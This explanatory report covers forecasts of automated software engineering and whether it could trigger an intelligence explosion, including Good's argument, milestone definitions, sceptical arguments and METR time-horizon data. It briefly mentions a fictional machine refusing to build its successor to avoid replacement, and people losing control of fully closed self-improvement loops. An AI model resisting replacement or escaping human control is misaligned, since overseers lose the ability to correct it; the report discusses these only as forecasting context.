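# Forecasting automated software engineering and judging whether it leads to an intelligence explosion

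## What is being forecast, and how coding is supposed to lead to an intelligence explosion

Software engineering is the work of producing and maintaining software, which includes deciding what to build, designing it, writing the code, testing it and reviewing other people's changes. AI systems already write most of the code at some leading AI companies. Forecasters of automated software engineering estimate when AI will be able to do all the other tasks too.

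Automated software engineering gets far more attention than automated accounting would because AI systems are software. If AI can do all the work of building software, it can do a good part of the work of building better AI, which can then do the same work faster. If each improvement sped up the next, the result would be an intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid and accelerating AI progress driven by AI.

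A forecast of this kind therefore combines a date for a capability with a causal account of what follows, and someone can accept one without the other. For example, they might expect fully automated coding within a year but also expect a lack of chips to stall AI progress soon afterwards.

### Good's argument

The argument for an intelligence explosion predates the technology. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. Good called the first such machine "the last invention that man need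 ever make", provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

The argument gets most of its strength from the definition, since a machine that beats everyone at everything also beats everyone at designing machines. But the definition doesn't settle how fast machines would improve. If improvements get harder to find, each better designer might still take longer to find the next one than its predecessor did, and the result would be a series of better machines with no explosion. Good came closest to discussing pace when he answered B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television that nobody need build a machine with a man's intelligence, because it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be uneconomical. But he thought it fairly probable that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent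 machine for twice the money, a figure that was a guess.

An earlier version is closer to the argument people make today. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) required only a machine "good enough", at a cost of perhaps $100 million, for people to set it to work on designing a better one, not a machine that surpasses everyone. He also expected a very short transition between having no very good machine and having a great many, because he thought a mechanical brain would be of little use until it was near the critical size. But companies have sold useful coding tools for years while those tools fell well short of replacing a researcher. This removes Good's reason for expecting a short transition, although there are other reasons to expect one.

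Forecasters now use "takeoff" to mean the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far above it. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note from an organisation that measures AI capabilities, distinguishes takeoff from "timelines", meaning the time until AI automates coding or research. The distinction matters because evidence about one can be of little use in forecasting the other. For example, a record of AI completing longer and longer programming tasks helps with forecasting timelines but gives little guidance on how fast AI would progress once no human researcher was needed.

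### Why programming comes first

The forecasts concern coding agents, which are language models with access to code files and programming tools. A programmer who asks a chatbot for code has to copy the answer into a file and test it, while a coding agent edits the code, runs it, reads the error messages and tries again. *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes this change at the company. Staff wrote all their code by hand until 2023, pasted in short snippets from chatbots until 2025, and then moved to agents that edited whole files. By 2026 the agents were running code themselves and handing hours of work to other agents.

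Programming is an obvious first target partly because of where AI progress comes from. One source is compute, or computing power. Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model, and a company can increase it by buying more chips, buying better ones or running them for longer. The other source is software progress, which means better algorithms, data and training methods, with the amount of compute held fixed. For example, OpenAI found that the compute needed to train an image-recognition system to a fixed standard fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019. Forecasters multiply the two sources and call the product effective compute. If a company trains a model with four times as much compute and uses methods that need a third as much for the same result, its effective compute rises twelvefold.

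A better training method can run on the machines a company already has, while new chips need factories that take years to build. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, defines a "software intelligence explosion" as AI improving AI software so fast that progress keeps accelerating with no additional hardware. This would be the quickest kind of intelligence explosion and the one that depends most directly on programming.

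Code also suits the way companies now train models. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts a problem, a program checks the answer, and training makes outputs like the successful ones more likely. The method needs answers that a program can check, and programmers can write tests for code and run them thousands of times at little cost. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026), a sceptical essay, credits the method with several recent gains in coding and mathematics.

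AI companies employ many programmers, who can use a new model before anyone outside the company does, so these companies are the first place where automated programming could have an effect. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, note that OpenAI's Codex, Google's AntiGravity and Anthropic's Claude Code all aim at software engineering, and that AI generates half of the new code at Google.

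### The chain, and what has to hold at each link

The modern argument for an intelligence explosion needs more steps than I. J. Good's because it starts from a machine that writes code well, while Good started from one that was already better than people at every intellectual task.

1. AI writes most of the code, while people decide what to build and check the results.
2. AI does all of the software engineering.
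3. AI research speeds up, because researchers get their experiments built sooner.
4. AI does the research itself, including the choice of what to try.
5. Each generation of AI builds the next one, and does it in less time than the last generation took.

Each of the four transitions can fail separately. A forecaster who gives each one an 80% chance, assuming the previous one has happened, ends up with a 41% chance that all four happen.

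**From writing most of the code to doing all of the engineering.** Anthropic describes how its engineers' work changes with experience. Beginners get tasks that someone else has specified, such as fixing a broken export button. More experienced engineers get a goal without a method, such as finding out why the network slows down under heavy load. The most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter. All of these jobs involve writing code, but they also involve other work. To automate all of the engineering, AI has to take over the work that has no clear specification and no automatic test, and it has to check code well enough that nobody needs to read it. Anthropic reports that human review has already become a bottleneck there because people have so much more code to read.

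**From automated engineering to faster research.** For automated engineering to speed up research, coding must be one of the things holding research back. Chan and colleagues divide AI research and development into coming up with ideas and ranking them, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results, with most of the programming falling under designing experiments. Automation will greatly speed up a team that spends its time waiting for engineers, but it will mostly lengthen the queue of experiments for a team that spends its time waiting for compute. Because progress depends on compute as well as labour, a gain in staff productivity does not produce an equal gain in the pace of progress. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) stress in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that speeding up the overall pace of progress by 1.7 times is a much bigger change than making employees 1.7 times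 as productive.

**From faster research to AI that does the research.** To do research itself, AI that can automate coding also needs what people in the field call research taste, which is skill at choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, treats taste as a separate ability from coding and gives it its own stage after coding is automated. The length of that stage depends on how much automated coding speeds up research, how good AI's taste is when the stage begins, and how quickly it improves from there.

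This looks like the weakest link. Salvaggio objects that training on checkable answers explains why models became good at code but gives no reason to expect them to become good at the rest of research. The essay describes a study from the summer of 2026 in which researchers gave models the questions behind unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, and had the papers' human authors grade the attempts. The models could engineer the scaffolding for an experiment but failed badly beyond that, ignoring feedback and persisting with approaches that obviously weren't working. This is roughly what one would expect if engineering skill had advanced faster than research taste.

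Anthropic replies to this kind of objection that AI research seldom depends on sudden insight. Ideas on the scale of the transformer, the network design behind current language models, arrive years apart. In between, people scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and agents are good at that routine. This is a good argument that research could speed up, with a few people of good judgement directing an enormous amount of work. It is a weaker argument for full automation, because people still have to decide what to scale up, and progress can go no faster than they can decide. Anthropic also suggests that models may eventually acquire taste, as they did the ability to explain jokes.

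**From automated research to ever faster generations.** A company can copy automated researchers, which gives them a large advantage over human ones. Training a model takes far more compute than running it. Forethought estimated in 2025 that the hardware used to train a leading model could then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, each producing about ten words a second. The first AI researchers might still be inefficient. If a model had to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. Forethought expects the compute needed for the same work to fall soon afterwards.

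A large new workforce speeds up research once. For research to keep accelerating, each improvement must arrive faster than the last, which Forethought illustrates with a toy example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers yield enough knowledge to halve the cost of running an AI researcher. After two months, the same chips can therefore run two researchers. Suppose the next halving takes six papers and the one after that eighteen. Two researchers need three months to write the six, and four researchers need four and a half months to write the eighteen. Progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling. Now suppose the second halving takes only three papers. Two researchers finish in a month and a half, and if the requirement keeps growing at that rate, each later halving takes less time than the one before. Research accelerates only if the number of papers needed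 for each halving is less than double the previous number. When Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, he was in effect assuming that this condition holds in the real world.

People often call the whole process recursive self-improvement. Anthropic uses the term for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy. Salvaggio reasonably asks what the "self" is, since a coding agent that writes training code for next year's model is improving a different model, much as an engineer might train a replacement. Good knew a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to do this because it does not want to be put out of a job. He thought the problem could be overcome, since the machine could gradually improve itself by acquiring new equipment.

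### The milestones

Forecasters need to be able to tell whether a predicted event has happened. "AI automates coding" is too vague for that, so they use several more precise milestones. The AI Futures Project defined the Automated Coder and the later milestones, except for ASARA, which Forethought defined.

| Milestone | Test | What people may still be doing |
|---|---|---|
| Share of code written by AI | Count the code that AI produced | Choosing, designing and reviewing, and directing all the research |
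| Automated Coder (AC) | The leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Deciding which experiments are worth running |
| AI Systems for AI R&D Automation (ASARA) | AI can replace any remote research or development worker at a leading AI company | Nothing that the research depends on |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | A company would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI | Perhaps advising; the company could manage without them |
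| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI matches or beats the top human experts on nearly every cognitive task | Physical work |
| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | AI's lead over the best humans is twice their lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks | Physical work |

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives a short definition of the Automated Coder that compares AI working alone with engineers working alone. An AI could meet this definition while the company kept every engineer, because engineers working with AI might still outperform AI alone. The usual description, "full automation of coding", is therefore a little too strong. The forecasting model uses a stricter definition. A present-day company that replaced all its human coders with the AI, and gave the AI 5% of the company's compute, would have to work as fast as it would with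 human coders and no AI. An AI that needed half the company's compute would not qualify.

To count as a Superhuman AI Researcher in the model, an AI must first qualify as an Automated Coder. Using 1% of the company's compute, it must also match the research judgement, or "taste", that the company would have if all its human researchers were as good as its best one. The group's earlier work set a far higher bar for the same milestone, requiring the AI to match the project's best researchers if they were thirty times as fast and thirty times as numerous. Old and new dates for this milestone therefore refer to different events.

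The broader milestones are harder to define precisely. The model's working test for TED-AI is whether the system could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. A system could pass that test and still be worse than the best specialist in some field, so the test and the one-line definition may be met at different times. A superintelligence must exceed the best human by twice as much as the best human exceeds the median professional, which the AI Futures Project measures in standard deviations. If the best human is three standard deviations above the median professional at some task, a superintelligence must be nine above. No human population has ever been large enough to contain such a person, and it is not obvious how anyone would confirm that an AI had reached that level.

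### One company, two answers

If AI writes 90% of a company's code, but engineers still choose what to build and review its output, automation is nearly complete when measured by the share of code AI writes.

The Automated Coder test is which the company would keep if it had to give up either its engineers or its AI. The engineers could still build the software without AI, though more slowly because they would be writing code by hand. Without engineers, the agents would keep producing code at full speed, but nobody would decide whether it was the right code or catch a change that will break something in a month. A company in that position would keep its engineers, so it does not have an Automated Coder and is even further from having a Superhuman AI Researcher.

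However, the 90% share alone doesn't show whether the milestone has been reached. Suppose the engineers review everything out of caution, but the agents could choose and check the work just as well. The share of code is still 90%, yet the company would now rather keep the AI than the engineers, so the milestone has been reached. The milestone depends on what would happen if the engineers or the AI left, which can't be determined from a code repository.

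Anthropic is close to this case. Its leaders say Claude writes at least 90% of its code, including scripts and experimental code, while its engineers direct and review. The company also grades its AI research and development tasks on a scale from the research group Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works with no human intervention). IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, reports that Anthropic found Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of this work in August 2026 and led about 26% of it. Claude models did the grading, and they rated none of the work as fully autonomous.

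## The arguments that AI will surpass human programmers, and the case that this is overstated

IT之家 reports that the share of Anthropic's AI research and development led by Claude rose from less than 1% in February 2026 to about 26% six months later. Claude leads a task when it does most of the work from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. People who expect AI to surpass human programmers cite this growth, while doubters point out that Claude still did none of the work entirely by itself.

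### The case for

The argument that AI will surpass programmers combines four claims: reinforcement learning works well where a program can check the answer, programs can check a lot of code, AI can run as thousands of fast copies, and nobody has found a part of programming that machines can't learn.

Good evidence supports the claim about reinforcement learning. Each time Anthropic releases a model, staff ask it to make code that trains a small AI system run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. People seem unlikely to catch up on tasks like this one.

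It is less clear how much of programming automatic checks can cover. A test suite can confirm that a change does what the tests look for, but *How to fully automate software engineering* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025) points out that other qualities are much harder to grade automatically. These include how well an agent serves a customer who has no full technical specification in mind, whether its code will be easy to maintain, and whether it avoided "trapdoor" decisions, which a team can't easily reverse later. A test for a broken button takes seconds to run, while the problems caused by a badly organised codebase may take a year to appear. The success of reinforcement learning is therefore strong evidence about the parts of the job that can be checked automatically, but weaker evidence about the rest.

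Running many fast copies of a model also helps most when their work can be scored. In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which a group of Claude agents worked in parallel on an open problem in AI safety, how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The score was how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models. Without a rubric, somebody has to work out which of the agents' many proposals are any good. Erdil and colleagues noted in 2025 that companies could already run tens of millions of copies of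 a model and still couldn't replace an engineer.

Many sceptics accept that machines could, in principle, do every part of programming. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) describes a "responsible" scepticism that allows machines, in principle, to reproduce any human ability, and disputes only how soon and how dramatically they will. But that principle was just as true in 1986, so it can't be used to predict when this will happen. Anthropic calls it "genuinely unclear" whether today's training methods can produce the judgement needed to choose good problems. Nobody has shown that this judgement is out of reach, or demonstrated a method that reliably produces it.

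### How Mechanize expects it to happen

Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu give the most concrete account of how AI might learn the whole job. They run Mechanize, which builds training environments for AI companies, so they have a commercial interest in the approach they recommend.

Erdil and colleagues at Mechanize observe that by 2025 models outperformed most engineers on narrow coding tasks, yet engineers still had to watch their agents closely. They think the underlying reason is that machine learning is much less efficient than the human brain. They propose supplying far more and better data, since large amounts of computation have beaten clever handcrafted methods in the past. Nobody could have trained GPT-4 on the text that existed in 1980, however much compute they had, and Mechanize thinks coding agents were similarly limited by data in 2025.

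Training would start with data from professionals doing the job. A model that always fails gets no reward to learn from, so imitation has to bring it to the point where it sometimes succeeds. The next stage would be reinforcement learning in simulated workplaces much richer than those of 2025. Erdil and colleagues compare training in the 2025 environments to learning software engineering with no internet access and at most two collaborators. If the environments became varied enough, they expect models to acquire the general skill of learning on the job. Companies could then deploy the models and let them learn from real successes and failures.

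Scoring what a model does in these richer environments is difficult, though some of this looks solvable. A company could grade maintainability by giving an agent's code to other agents, asking them for ten further changes and measuring how much work the changes take. It could grade the handling of vague requests by simulating a customer who reveals hidden requirements only in answer to good questions. Mechanize's later job advertisement, *Software Engineer*, suggests that the problem remains, since it says models still fail at the "judgment-heavy parts" of the work. But Mechanize also tells applicants that they will spend most of their time prompting coding agents, and that AI already does part of the work of creating training tasks.

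Mechanize doesn't expect engineers to disappear soon. Compilers generate nearly all machine code, and software libraries now do what web developers in 2000 wrote by hand, yet the number of engineers has grown. Erdil and colleagues count software engineering as fully automated only when technology companies need nobody with engineering expertise. They think this would take an AI that can do nearly everything a person does at a computer, so it might come after AI has taken over a large share of other office work, even though programming was one of the first jobs AI changed. This test is much stricter than the Automated Coder, which still allows people to decide which experiments are worth running. A forecaster could therefore expect an Automated Coder soon and agree with Mechanize that full automation will come late.

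### Brooks and the difficulty of deciding what to build

The best-known argument on the other side comes from *No Silver Bullet*, in which the computer scientist Fred Brooks (1986) divided the difficulties of software into accidental and essential ones. Accidental difficulties come from the tools, such as awkward programming languages and slow machines. Essential difficulties come from the software itself. Somebody has to work out a precise structure of data and algorithms, make it fit the arbitrary rules of many human institutions, and keep changing it as people find new uses for it. Brooks thought the great advances of the past, such as high-level languages, had removed only accidental difficulties.

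Brooks also pointed out that if a tool removes a share *a* of the work and leaves the rest unchanged, output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − *a*). A tenfold gain would require removing nine-tenths of the work, and he doubted that accidental difficulties still took up that much. The same formula applies to coding agents. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine-learning conference, Narayanan (2026) estimates that coding and debugging were perhaps a third of a software engineer's work. If AI made that third instantaneous and changed nothing else, output would rise by only half.

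AI may not leave the rest unchanged, however. Brooks expected no tenfold gain from AI, but he was writing about the AI of 1986. He thought speech and image recognition would make little difference to programming because the hard thing about software is "deciding what one wants to say, not saying it". He was more hopeful about "expert systems", which apply rules taken from human experts, because they could pass on the best programmers' experience to inexperienced ones. Today's coding agents do a lot of the design and testing themselves, and Brooks counted both as essential difficulties, along with choosing the software's purpose. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tried one setting after another, traced the crash to an obscure debugging flag and confirmed a fix in about two hours, where an engineer would normally have needed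 two or three days. Brooks also classed coping with arbitrary complexity in other people's systems as essential, so his line between essential and accidental work no longer separates what only people can do from what machines can do.

His point about clients has held up better. Brooks thought that no client, even with an engineer's help, could fully specify a modern product before trying some versions of it. Automatic checking doesn't solve this, because even a mathematical proof that a program is correct shows only that it meets its specification. The point also counts against Mechanize-style training, where the agent has to uncover requirements that a simulated customer already has, because real customers may not form any until they see a prototype.

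This argument shows that the work is hard, but not that human engineers have an advantage at it, since they can't read the client's mind either. Brooks's own remedy was to build quick prototypes and let the client react, and AI can build prototypes very quickly. A client who once saw one version a quarter could see ten in a week. The limit would then be the client's time and patience, whether a human or an AI does the engineering.

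### What people would keep

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor generalise this doubt in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they also call "normal" despite their enormous effects. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because organisations must turn new methods into products, adopt them and reorganise around them. They also expect a growing share of human work to consist of specifying tasks and controlling AI. They think self-improvement is more likely to be a gradual increase in automation than a sudden event. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that many limits on AI's power lie outside the systems themselves, so AI can't remove them by improving its own design.

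Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, call software development a "decide-execute-deliver sandwich". A team decides what to build, builds it, and delivers something it understands well enough to answer for. AI has shortened the building step, but they think deciding and delivering will remain hard to automate even as models improve.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that delegating decisions to AI moves people up to harder ones. Once a company can hand a decision to AI, its competitors can too, so the decision stops being a source of advantage and people move on. Since software keeps getting more complex, they see no limit to this process. *AI is not normal technology* asks in reply whether there can be infinitely many jobs for people to move to. The argument also requires people to remain better than AI at the harder decisions. If AI became the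 best at the highest-level decisions too, competition would reward the company that handed those over.

Their argument about delivery depends less on what AI can do. Society can choose, through law and shared norms, to keep people accountable for software even if AI is better at every part of the work. This is a good reason to expect banks and hospitals to keep their engineers, but a weaker reason to expect people to remain a bottleneck inside an AI company, where an intelligence explosion would begin, because no customer depends on an experimental training script. The company might still want people to supervise its agents for safety, but competitive pressure might lead it to accept less supervision than a hospital would.

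### Narayanan's chain

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026), which first published the 26% figure, set off speculation about an intelligence explosion. Narayanan responded in September 2026 with a note on the aisnakeoil Substack. He distinguished six things that commentators were treating as nearly the same: task delegation, task automation, process automation, faster progress, recursive self-improvement and an intelligence explosion. His reasons apply to the links between these six roughly as follows.

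| Link | Narayanan's reason for doubt |
|---|---|
| From delegating tasks to automating them | Many teams already have AI write almost all their code, and they still need engineers |
| From automating tasks to automating the whole process | People keep the "interstitial" tasks, which lie between the specified ones and resist specification |
| From automating the process to faster progress | Researchers can produce more without the field advancing faster |
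| From faster progress to recursive self-improvement | He gives no technical obstacle, but wants regulation of a fully closed loop because people could lose control of it |
| From recursive self-improvement to an intelligence explosion | The remaining bottlenecks are external |

Narayanan accepts that people can delegate a great deal to AI, and that it might even automate every specifiable task in most cognitive jobs. In his keynote, he called self-improvement achievable in the lab, but pointed out that the term covers very different achievements. A company could claim self-improvement after a model suggested many small changes to its own design, tested them automatically and kept the ones that worked. That would fall far short of replacing the hundreds of thousands of people whose ideas now improve AI. His main disagreements are about whether automating individual tasks would automate the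 whole process, and how much self-improvement would achieve.

If interstitial tasks are the tasks that nobody has managed to specify, then people will keep them by definition, and the claim doesn't predict how many there will be. It becomes a prediction if it means that these tasks will keep taking up a lot of human time. There is some evidence against that. Anthropic's staff also give Claude problems that have no clear specification, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like. Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded on 76% of the most open-ended of these in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another Claude model judged the sessions, so the exact figure is less trustworthy, but the direction seems clear. AI needs less specification than it used to, much as an experienced engineer needs less than a beginner.

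Progress can also be very fast despite a human bottleneck. By Brooks's formula, if people keep a twentieth of the work and AI makes everything else instantaneous, output rises twentyfold. Narayanan could answer that the human share won't stay that small, because he thinks the work of deciding and delivering is arguably growing as coding takes less work.

It is harder to see why people would keep the interstitial tasks if AI had good judgement. Narayanan says his team found that AI agents lacked creativity and judgement, but he does not rely on this in the note because those limits might soon disappear. His remaining reasons are that the tasks are hard to formalise and that people should keep them to stay in control. The need for control is a reason to want a human bottleneck, but it makes one more likely only if companies or governments act on it.

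### Doing tasks and choosing them

Many arguments about AI programmers conflate the claim that AI will carry out any programming task it is given with the claim that it will decide well which tasks to do. Suppose a company asks AI to rewrite its payment system in a new language, and the AI does so flawlessly over a weekend. This would be strong evidence for the first claim, but no evidence about whether the company should have rewritten the system or whether the AI would have suggested something more useful.

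In mathematics, AI can help solve a very hard problem without having to choose it. Williams reports that in November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in the subject. This makes it hard to defend the suggestion in Narayanan's July keynote that language models were nowhere close to great feats of human invention. But mathematicians had stated the problem precisely long before, others can check a proof, and AI's share of the work, though extraordinarily difficult, did not include deciding whether the hypothesis was worth proving.

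There is less evidence on how well models choose what to do next. Anthropic examined 129 moments at which one of its researchers, while working with Claude, had taken an unhelpful direction. It gave models the work up to that moment and had them propose a next step. Another Claude, given the outcome of the session, compared the proposal with the researcher's choice. Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, had the better suggestion 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview reached 64% in April 2026. These results show improvement between models, but not that the model has better judgement than the researchers, because Anthropic deliberately selected moments when the researcher had chosen badly. These were also small decisions within an investigation that a person had already chosen, and Anthropic says that large gaps remain when Claude has to choose the goal.

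Superintelligence by definition covers virtually all cognitive tasks, including both writing code and choosing what to build. A system that wrote perfect code but chose its projects badly would therefore not qualify. Anyone who expects human engineers to keep better judgement than AI must either reject this definition or deny that superintelligence will arrive.

Some sceptics deny that superintelligence will arrive, while others object to the concept. Newport, in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, takes the first position. He thinks nobody knows how to build such a machine or whether one is possible, and that if it is, many key innovations are still missing. Narayanan and Kapoor take the second, and *AI as Normal Technology* calls the concept "incoherent as usually conceptualized". They deny that intelligence is a single scale, and they think the useful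 comparison is between AI acting alone and people acting with AI's help. They concede that a chess player paired with AI can hardly do better than accept its moves, but they regard chess as unusual because speed matters so much in it.

Part of this dispute about definitions can be tested by comparing engineers who work with AI to AI alone. If the engineers make better decisions, Narayanan and Kapoor are right about programming. If the engineers do best by accepting whatever the AI proposes, programming has become like chess. Speeding up a piece of code already looks close to that point, but deciding what a hospital's record system should do does not.

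Narayanan and Kapoor also think that people are already near the limit of what anyone can achieve at some tasks, such as forecasting elections, because so much depends on chance. The success of a new product may be similarly hard to predict. However, AI could still replace people at such tasks by doing them equally well for less money.

People might also keep the authority to decide after losing their advantage in judgement. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* notes that Narayanan, in an interview, seems to describe a future in which chief executives defer to AI on most or all of their big decisions.

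### Whether AI can learn judgement

The main reply to the sceptics is that AI might learn to specify and choose tasks, since people do. Junior engineers are usually bad at both and improve with experience. Anthropic makes this kind of argument when it suggests that models may eventually acquire research taste.

Sceptics answer that feedback on judgement is slow and scarce. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan agrees that AI can learn to handle unusual cases, but says it will often have to do so inside real organisations doing real tasks. Those organisations have to wait for the results, and may not want to be test subjects while the system makes mistakes. A test that produces a result every minute produces more than half a million a year, while product decisions that each take a quarter to play out produce four if they are made one after another. It is also hard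 to tell whether a product succeeded because of the decision or because of something else that happened that quarter.

A company could gather more feedback by deploying one model in thousands of organisations, if they agreed to share what happened. People develop good judgement from perhaps a few dozen projects, so a sufficiently efficient learner doesn't need much feedback. Mechanize's founders acknowledge that current AI doesn't learn that efficiently. They are betting that practice in rich simulated workplaces will teach models to learn from limited experience, while the sceptics expect that most of the practice will have to come from real work.

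AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that within two to ten years AI will enter a loop of self-improvement and become so capable that claims about what it can't do will be irrelevant. As a reply to the argument about judgement, this is partly circular, because AI would need good research judgement to run such a loop without people. But people could supply the judgement at first while AI did everything else, and the faster research might then find better ways to teach AI that judgement. AI research also gives quicker feedback than most software products do. A small training experiment can finish in hours and produce a score, although the largest training runs take months and companies can afford few of them. AI may therefore learn which experiments are worth running before it learns what a hospital or a bank needs from its software. Much of AI research could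 then be automated while ordinary software companies still employed engineers.

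## Measuring how long a programming task AI can finish

AI learns fastest from work that a program can score, and the best-known measure of its progress in programming uses such work. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page that METR updates as companies release new models, gives each model a 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model is expected to complete half the time.

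A two-hour horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long AI can work alone, as people often assume. Agents usually finish several times faster than a person would. Having a lot of work to do also doesn't make a task long. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one. In a long task the steps depend on each other, as when someone debugs a complex system and every fix reveals a new problem.

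### How METR measures a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest is to pick which of four files is most likely to contain a password. A nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation. A 56-minute task is to write a script that converts data from one format to another, after working out the rules from examples. One of the eight-hour tasks is to make a program for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster.

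METR starts by paying skilled people to do the tasks as quickly as they can, with the same instructions and tools that the AI will get. These people average about five years of relevant experience. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, which is less affected by one very slow attempt than an ordinary average would be. If nobody has finished a task under timed conditions, a researcher estimates its length.

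The model then attempts each task several times, and METR marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. Finally, it fits a curve to the results. METR's account of its statistics from March 2026 gives a formula that is equivalent to this one:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The probability of success follows a logistic curve when plotted against the logarithm of t, an S-shape that slopes down from near-certain success to near-certain failure. METR chooses the h and β that make the observed results most likely. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

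Suppose an invented model makes 80 attempts at tasks of each of five lengths:

| Human time | Successes out of 80 | Observed rate | Rate on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 minutes | 76 | 95% | 94% |
| 30 minutes | 62 | 78% | 80% |
| 2 hours | 42 | 53% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 15 | 19% | 20% |
| 32 hours | 5 | 6% | 6% |

The best fit has an h of about two hours and a β of about 1, so the 50% horizon is about two hours and the 80% horizon is a quarter of that, or about thirty minutes. A model with the same h and a β of 0.6 would have an 80% horizon of only about twelve minutes, because its success rate rises more slowly as tasks get shorter than two hours.

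A model's chance of success can vary widely among tasks that are about as long as its 50% horizon. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about two hours and seventeen minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Better results can also lower a model's measured 50% horizon. When METR recalculated Claude Opus 4.6's results as if it had passed every task shorter than fifteen minutes, its 50% horizon fell from twelve hours to nine, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. Removing the stray failures on easy tasks made the best-fitting curve steeper, so it dropped to 50% at a shorter task length. A difference of a few hours between two leading models may therefore reflect the curve fitting more than the models' abilities.

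### From an hour to 27 hours

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues estimated that leading models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and that the longest horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. METR has since revised its tasks twice.

| Date | Tasks | Horizon of a leading model | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 170 | About 50 minutes (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | About 7 months since 2019 |
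| January 2026 | 228 (version 1.1) | 5 hours 20 minutes (Claude Opus 4.5) | 196 days since 2019, 131 since 2023, 89 since 2024 |
| March 2026 | 228 (version 1.1) | About 12 hours (Claude Opus 4.6) | |
| November 2026 | New, harder tasks | Up to 27 hours | About 3.6 months |

Progress was at first slower than some people expected. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) wrote that there had been reasonable arguments for expecting an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of little more than two hours. Opus 4.6 passed eight hours about six months later.

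Part of the apparent acceleration came from changing the tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) added 73 tasks, dropped 15 and altered 53. On the new set, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. For the same models, these changes shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131.

By spring the new set was too easy as well. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June it ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities.

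On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported results on harder tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested on coding and optimisation. The reported doubling time of 3.6 months means roughly tenfold growth a year, compared with just over threefold at the old pace. Going from 50 minutes to 27 hours in twenty months works out at one doubling every four months, close to the reported rate, although the two measurements used different tasks.

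### Tasks that need judgement

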